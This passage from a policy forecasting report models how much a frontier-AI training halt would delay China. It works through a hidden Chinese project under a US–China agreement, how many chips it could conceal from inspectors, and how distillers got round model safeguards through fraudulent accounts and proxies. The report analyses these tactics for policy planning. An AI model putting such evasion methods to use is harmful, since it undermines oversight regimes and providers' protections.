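Starting the halt earlier adds much more delay if China's compute is frozen. If the halt begins three years before the leader would have reached TED-AI, instead of one, the middle estimate of the delay rises from 3.3 to about 23 years with frozen compute, and from 1.5 to 3.1 years if compute grows as forecast. If China's research capacity doubles every year, the delay rises only from 1.0 to 1.3 years.

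### Which inputs move the delay most

The next table starts from the middle estimate in Case 2 and changes one input at a time. China's compute varies from about 0.64 to 1.7 times its middle estimate, the same proportions as ChinaTalk's 90 percent range around its median. The exponent's range comes from the AI Futures Project's 80 percent interval for *N*. With no inputs changed, the delay is 3.3 years if China's compute is frozen and 1.5 years if it grows as forecast.

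| Input | Range tried | Delay in years, frozen | Delay in years, growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share pooled, *m* | 90% to 15% | 1.9–9.0 | 1.0–3.1 |
| Leader's time to TED-AI, *b* | 9 to 18 months | 2.3–5.8 | 1.3–1.9 |
| Chip efficiency, *e* | 1 to 0.4 | 2.4–5.3 | 1.2–2.2 |
| China's compute | 6.2 to 2.3 million H100e | 2.0–4.8 | 1.0–2.0 |
| Exponent from *k* to *N* | 0.54 to 0.90 | 2.3–3.8 | 1.2–1.7 |
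| Leader's compute | 3.6 to 4.9 million H100e | 2.9–3.7 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Catch-up time, *C* | 5 to 15 months | 3.1–3.9 | 1.4–1.9 |

Growth in China's research capacity also belongs near the top of this list. If that capacity doubles every year instead of staying flat, the delay falls from 3.3 years to 1.0, a slightly larger change than pooling makes in the last column.

Pooling ranks first partly because its range is so wide. The largest project might have anywhere from 15 to 90 percent of China's chips, depending on a decision the Chinese government has not made. The order changes when each input is increased by the same 10 percent. With China's compute frozen, increasing *b* by that much adds about five months to the delay, increasing the exponent adds just over four, and increasing *k* adds between three and four, whichever part of *k* changes. Increasing *C* adds less than one month.

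A forecaster who has time to improve only one input should probably study how a Chinese national project would work, because better evidence could narrow that range a lot. Another month spent on the catch-up time, *C*, would hardly change the answer, although *C* still matters most to a government that plans to resume training before China catches up.

The inputs also affect one another. A government that pools its chips will probably catch up sooner and may also buy more of them, so changing *m* alone understates the effect of pooling.

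### Case 3: a hidden project under a US–China agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A* includes a branch in which China joins the agreement and secretly runs its own project. One of the authors explained the branch's numbers in an online discussion. The hidden project has about 500,000 H100e, and the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of it for AI research. The hidden project has 0.25 percent of the world total, so *c* is 0.9975.

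The estimate depends heavily on the numerator of *k*, which should be the leading project's research compute, not the whole industry's. If the leader had a quarter of the world's 100 million research H100e, an assumption that doesn't come from the scenario, dividing by the hidden project's 500,000 gives a *k* of 50. Using all 100 million would give 200.

The milestone is superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the table, the halt begins one year before the leader would have reached superintelligence. The hidden project starts with a copy of the frontier model, so *C* is zero, and it works alone with frozen compute.

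| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent from *k* to *N* | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| **Leader with a quarter of research compute, *k* = 50:** *N* | 8 | 21 | 34 |
| Delay | 11 years | 30 years | 48 years |
| **All research compute, *k* = 200:** *N* | 18 | 62 | 120 |
| Delay | 24 years | 89 years | 170 years |

Using the whole industry's research compute instead of the leader's triples the middle estimate. That would be right if, without a halt, every company learned immediately from all the others, as if the industry were a single project. Companies do copy one another, so the best value is probably somewhat above 50. Both *k* values are also far from the tenfold cut for which the AI Futures Project estimated *N*, so the longest delays are little more than extrapolation.

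### The scenario's dates

The scenario's hidden project is faster than this. One reader took the branch to imply that the project would reach TED-AI in 2043 and superintelligence around 2044. In the reader's account, the agreement is fully in place in early 2030, and companies that kept racing would have built superintelligence in 2031. The author who replied did not dispute these dates. However, the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* says superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. A run of the AI Futures Project's model with Kokotajlo's inputs is closer to the reader's date, with the Automated Coder in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later.

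On the reader's dates, the hidden project takes 14 years and the delay is 13 years. With *d* at 17 months, 14 years implies an *N* of about 10, which is half the middle estimate for a *k* of 50.

The reader objected that even this seemed too slow. The project had only about one year of ordinary progress left to make, so the reader didn't see why it would take more than ten years. Plan A also requires companies to publish their training code and algorithms, so the hidden project could read about nearly every new discovery. The reader thought it should only have to "finish the last mile".

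The author answered that compute is a key driver of progress, and that the hidden project has far less of it than a typical project. He accepted that how much algorithmic progress leaks is an open question. To limit leaks, Plan A slows algorithmic research and lets the legal projects advance mainly by adding chips, which a hidden project can't copy from a publication.

The answer is reasonable, but it depends on that slowdown. If participants continued research at the leader's old pace and published everything, the hidden project would be short only of training compute. With a *k* of 50 and a β of 0.6, *N* would be 4.3, and the project would finish in about six years. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic research by more than a factor of two, because they would have to judge many small improvements while officials were busy with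 other disputes.

Another of the scenario's authors estimates that a hidden project could use about 38 percent of the legal projects' progress if everything were published, 24 percent if only selected auditors and researchers saw the algorithms, and 7 percent under the strictest secrecy. These figures are judgments, so any calculation from them is rough. Suppose the legal projects cover the remaining distance to superintelligence evenly between 2030 and 2040. At 38 percent, leaks carry the hidden project 3.8 percent of the way each year, and its own research, at an *N* of 21, adds 3.3 percent. At that combined rate, it reaches superintelligence in 14 years, in 2044.

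The match with the reader's date is partly luck. In a separate comment, the author who answered the objection said the scenario's agreement starts a year before the Automated Coder. The hidden project would then have more than two years of ordinary progress to make instead of one, and the same calculation would give about 22 years.

### How many chips the project hides

The branch's 500,000 H100e is near the low end of the published estimates. The AI Futures Project's own median is 1.5 million, before subtracting any compute detected later. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that states could declare, which leaves up to 2 million H100e elsewhere. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors would find 98.5 percent, which would leave up to 3 million missing. The table shows how many years after early 2030 the hidden project reaches superintelligence,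 using one year of ordinary progress and the middle exponent.

| Hidden compute (H100e) | No leaks | 7% leaks | 24% leaks | 38% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 31 | 25 | 18 | 14 |
| 1.5 million | 13 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 million | 10 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 million | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Plan A allows superintelligence in 2040, so the hidden project shortens the delay only if it needs less than ten years. With 500,000 H100e, it always needs at least ten. With 1.5 million and full publication, it finishes about a year before 2040, and with 3 million it finishes before 2040 even if nothing leaks. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the plan's case is that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones. That is true of the project in the branch but much less certain for one with three times as many chips.

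Publication helps the smallest projects most. It cuts the wait by more than half for a project with 500,000 H100e but by only about a fifth for one with 3 million. The calculation is unreliable for very small projects, because it implies that even a project with no chips would finish in 26 years on leaks alone.

Chip failures would slow a hidden project and could keep it from finishing. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement believed that most chips fail after about five years of use. If half of the project's chips failed every five years and it could not replace them, its own research at an *N* of 21 would never reach superintelligence. Over its whole life, the project would do about five of the 17 months of the leader's work that it needs, measured on frozen inputs.

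Inspectors might also find a covert project. The author who answered the objection thought they would very likely find one with 500,000 H100e, and that by 2040 lie detectors and better ways of verifying AI use would make the participants very confident that no such project existed. The author who estimated the leaks still saw a risk of around 20 percent that a covert project would overtake the participants, or be on track to and force them to act.

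He considered a breakdown of the agreement more likely. A colleague estimated a 50 percent chance that the deal would collapse or seriously degrade in its first ten years. If that risk were the same every year and always meant a full collapse, the agreement would last an average of about seven of the ten years. After a collapse, participants would restart training with all the chips they had added in the meantime and would probably reach superintelligence long before a hidden project with 500,000 H100e.

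## Test the models against developers who had less compute

Nobody has observed a partial halt, so the nearest evidence comes from developers who have had to work with less compute. These include Chinese companies subject to American export controls and developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The two groups overlap because most Chinese companies release their best models openly, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

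### How far behind they are

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It has a separate index for cyber skills, which appears in its *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses benchmarks, some of them private, in five fields.

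| Source and period | Models behind the frontier | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | Best open-weight | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight | General | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese | General | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
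| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

Some of these differences come from how each organization measures the lag. For each day in its 2026 study, Epoch AI took the best open model available and measured the lag from the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Epoch AI applied that label if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of simulated reruns of the benchmark results. If it had instead required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag would have been six months instead of four.

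Epoch AI's method also counts from the last day the older model was the best, rather than from its release. Suppose a closed model is released in August and leads until mid-November, and an open model matches it the following April. That method gives a lag of about five months, while counting from the release gives about eight. AISI and CAISI compare release dates, which is closer to the definition of raw lead in the catch-up model.

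AISI gave each model 70 short cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also ran the models through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for cyber, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer than the headline range.

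AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models from the first nine months of 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests but widened slightly on Epoch AI's general measure. AISI warns that its results don't extend to other capabilities. The results also don't show whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber skill it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

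### What a model without diffusion predicts

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Institute for Progress estimates, according to ChinaTalk, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.

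The compute-growth model described earlier converts such a ratio into a lag of ln *k* / *g*, if both sides' compute grows at the same rate and the follower learns nothing from the leader. In a variation, the follower immediately knows all the leader's methods but can't train on the leader's models' answers. If better methods triple software efficiency each year, the lag in this variation is ln *k* / (*g* + ln 3).

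| Yearly growth in compute | What the follower gets from the leader | Lag if *k* = 10 | Lag if *k* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | Nothing | 17 months | 21 months |
| Fivefold | All methods at once | 10 months | 12 months |
| 2.2-fold | Nothing | 35 months | 42 months |
| 2.2-fold | All methods at once | 15 months | 18 months |

All these predicted lags are longer than the averages that Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI measured. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. That is close to the 12 months in the table, so the Institute may be assuming that Chinese developers know the leader's methods. If it is, a follower that had to find its own methods would be more than 13 months behind.

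Hidden chips probably can't explain the difference. With fivefold growth and no diffusion, a lag of seven months requires a *k* of about 2.6, so Chinese developers would need six times as much compute as the 16-fold estimate gives them. Smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute. If the estimate omitted them, including them would lower *k* only to about 11 and the predicted lag from 21 months to 18.

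### Why a short lag does not show independent speed

A developer that stays seven months behind the leader is advancing just as fast, but some of that speed may depend on having a leader to follow. ChinaTalk compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider can keep up with much less effort by staying close behind another.

Followers benefit from the leader in ways besides copying its models. Leading companies pay high prices for new datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice. According to ChinaTalk, vendors often sell these to more buyers at much lower prices a few months later. A follower that waits can therefore get the same training for less money.

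Simply knowing that something is possible also helps. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason step by step, several companies produced similar models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI gives an example from biology, in which a small academic team came fairly close to the performance of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with little public information about how it worked. Neither example shows how long the followers would have taken to make the discoveries on their own.

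This help mostly ends once a follower reaches a halted frontier, so the measured lags are useful for estimating the catch-up time, *C*, but provide little evidence about the slowdown factor, *N*.

### Copying and independent efficiency

There is good evidence that Chinese developers have tried to distill American models on a large scale. According to LawAI, Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One of the three, MiniMax, accounted for about 13 million exchanges and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software on its own. ChinaTalk reports that a campaign by Alibaba in September involved 151 million exchanges.

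Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per exchange. At that rate, MiniMax would have collected 130 to 325 billion tokens, while DeepSeek used about 4 billion to distill its R1 model into smaller ones. The amount of data was therefore large enough to matter, though we can't tell from it how much the resulting models improved.

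DeepSeek's R1 experiments give some idea of how much distillation helps. Epoch AI calculates that the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics test. Distillation helped less as the models got smaller. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

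Distillation is also a normal technique, which the Allen Institute for AI used to develop its open model Olmo 3 (CNAS, 2026). Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but other improvements contributed. Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it.

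The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, or half. Half of a 16-fold gap on a log scale is a factor of four, so this agrees with Epoch AI's guess. But the two estimates are not independent, because both rely partly on the R1 experiments.

If distillation had the same effect as four times more compute, it would lower a *k* of 16 to 4. With fivefold growth, the predicted lag would then be about six months for a follower that knew all the leader's methods and ten months for one that knew none. The Chinese lags of seven and eight months fall between these values. A model with a realistic amount of diffusion can therefore match these lags, but so could other combinations of inputs.

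*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese AI progress. Beren accepts that answers from frontier models are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason. But models usually develop strong reasoning through reinforcement learning on their own attempts, and a developer still has to run that training itself. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy what worked.

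Chinese developers have also found efficiency gains. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used to train o1. But an efficiency gain shortens the lag only if it helps the follower more than the leader. American companies can adopt the methods DeepSeek publishes, and their additional compute lets them test more ideas of their own. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect companies with less compute to find better methods faster.

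Independent efficiency helps explain how Chinese companies make good models with few chips, but diffusion better explains why they stay so close to companies with many more. The evidence is much weaker on how much of their progress comes from diffusion. In Gan's calibration, diffusion accounts for about 80 percent of the follower's progress, but the measured lags don't confirm a share that high.

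Recent restrictions on distillation could provide more evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI says its own testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. If distillation is important to Chinese developers' progress, they should fall further behind.

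*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that the gap might reach nine months. But Ahmed also blames export controls, so even a nine-month gap wouldn't isolate the effect of distillation. Distillers can also get around the restrictions. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and distillers can still see a coding model's actions when its reasoning is hidden.

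### Problems with the comparison

The choice of benchmark can change the estimated lag by months. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, compared with eight in CAISI's evaluation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79. On CAISI's private software test, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad.

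*How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks generally understate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two. Private tests can overstate it, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro on chips it rented and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

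The Chinese model Kimi K3 came out a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on offensive cyber tasks and found it well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3's earlier benchmark results, taken at face value, suggested it had caught up with the American frontier, but disputes that reading.

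Release dates also understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead to account for this, which raises Epoch AI's average for China from seven months to nine. If a follower's reliance on diffusion stays the same, *C* grows in proportion to the lead, so a range of 6 to 12 months based on a six-month lead would become 9 to 18 months with a nine-month lead.

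Another problem with the lag for open models is that it partly reflects decisions about what to release. OpenAI has published open-weight models despite having plenty of compute, and Alibaba keeps its best models closed. The Chinese lag is therefore the better measure of the effect of a compute shortage.

Export controls are not a good natural experiment because they did not cut China's compute by a known amount on a known date. The rules changed several times, and Chinese developers could still use older, compliant, rented and smuggled chips. Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips where they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

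The compute ratio may also have changed too little to be informative. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese companies has stayed about the same, and that this explains the fairly steady lag in capability, but it lacks good data on total compute budgets. If *k* was roughly constant, the record can't show how the lag would respond to a larger or smaller *k*, which forecasters need to know.

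### Which assumptions the evidence supports

The measured lags support including diffusion in any estimate of *C*. They also fit the prediction that a follower with less compute keeps a roughly constant lag as long as its compute grows as fast as the leader's.

Developers who had less compute also provide a rough check on the catch-up rate. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. On these numbers, the compute needed for that level of capability fell about 15-fold a year, close to Scher's median of 16-fold.

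Another pair of models implies a very different rate. Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, has an Epoch AI score of 148.2 compared with GPT-5's 150.0, and their uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. Epoch AI estimates Kimi K2.5's training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the two models are equally capable, the rate is about 170-fold a year. Because the rate varies so much between pairs, a single pair is weak evidence for any particular rate.

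These data can't test the larger parts of the delay estimate. No follower in the record lost access to the leader's new work or stopped adding chips, so the record doesn't show how fast a follower would advance alone or how much a project would slow down if its compute were frozen. It also contains no case of a follower with few chips working alone after AI had automated most research, which is the situation the three worked cases depend on.

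### What a better test would measure

Benchmark scores are too imprecise to show the effect of a pause as short as OpenAI's in 2026. The frontier rose by about 8 points on Epoch AI's index between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about a point a month. Even if a three-week pause had stopped all progress, it would have lowered the frontier by less than a point. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 alone is about 10 points wide.

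A complete halt would also take a long time to produce clear results. Suppose a follower starts six months, or six points, behind. In the first six months, it would gain six points if it didn't rely on diffusion, and about four if it relied on diffusion as much as Gan's follower does. After a year the difference would be about six points, which might be large enough to detect, but by then the follower would have caught up in either case.

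Without waiting for a halt, researchers could compare how long followers take to match frontier models that anyone can query with how long they take to match those that companies keep private. If distillation matters, followers should take longer to match the private ones. The comparison would require private tests and honest reporting of when each company first had the model, a date outsiders rarely know.

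A developer could measure the effect of distillation more directly by training the same large model twice, once with answers from a leading model and once without, and scoring both versions on private tests. To estimate *N* as well, researchers would need to follow several teams without access to newer frontier models and record each team's experiment compute, training compute and progress. Those records would show how much a compute shortage slows a team working alone.
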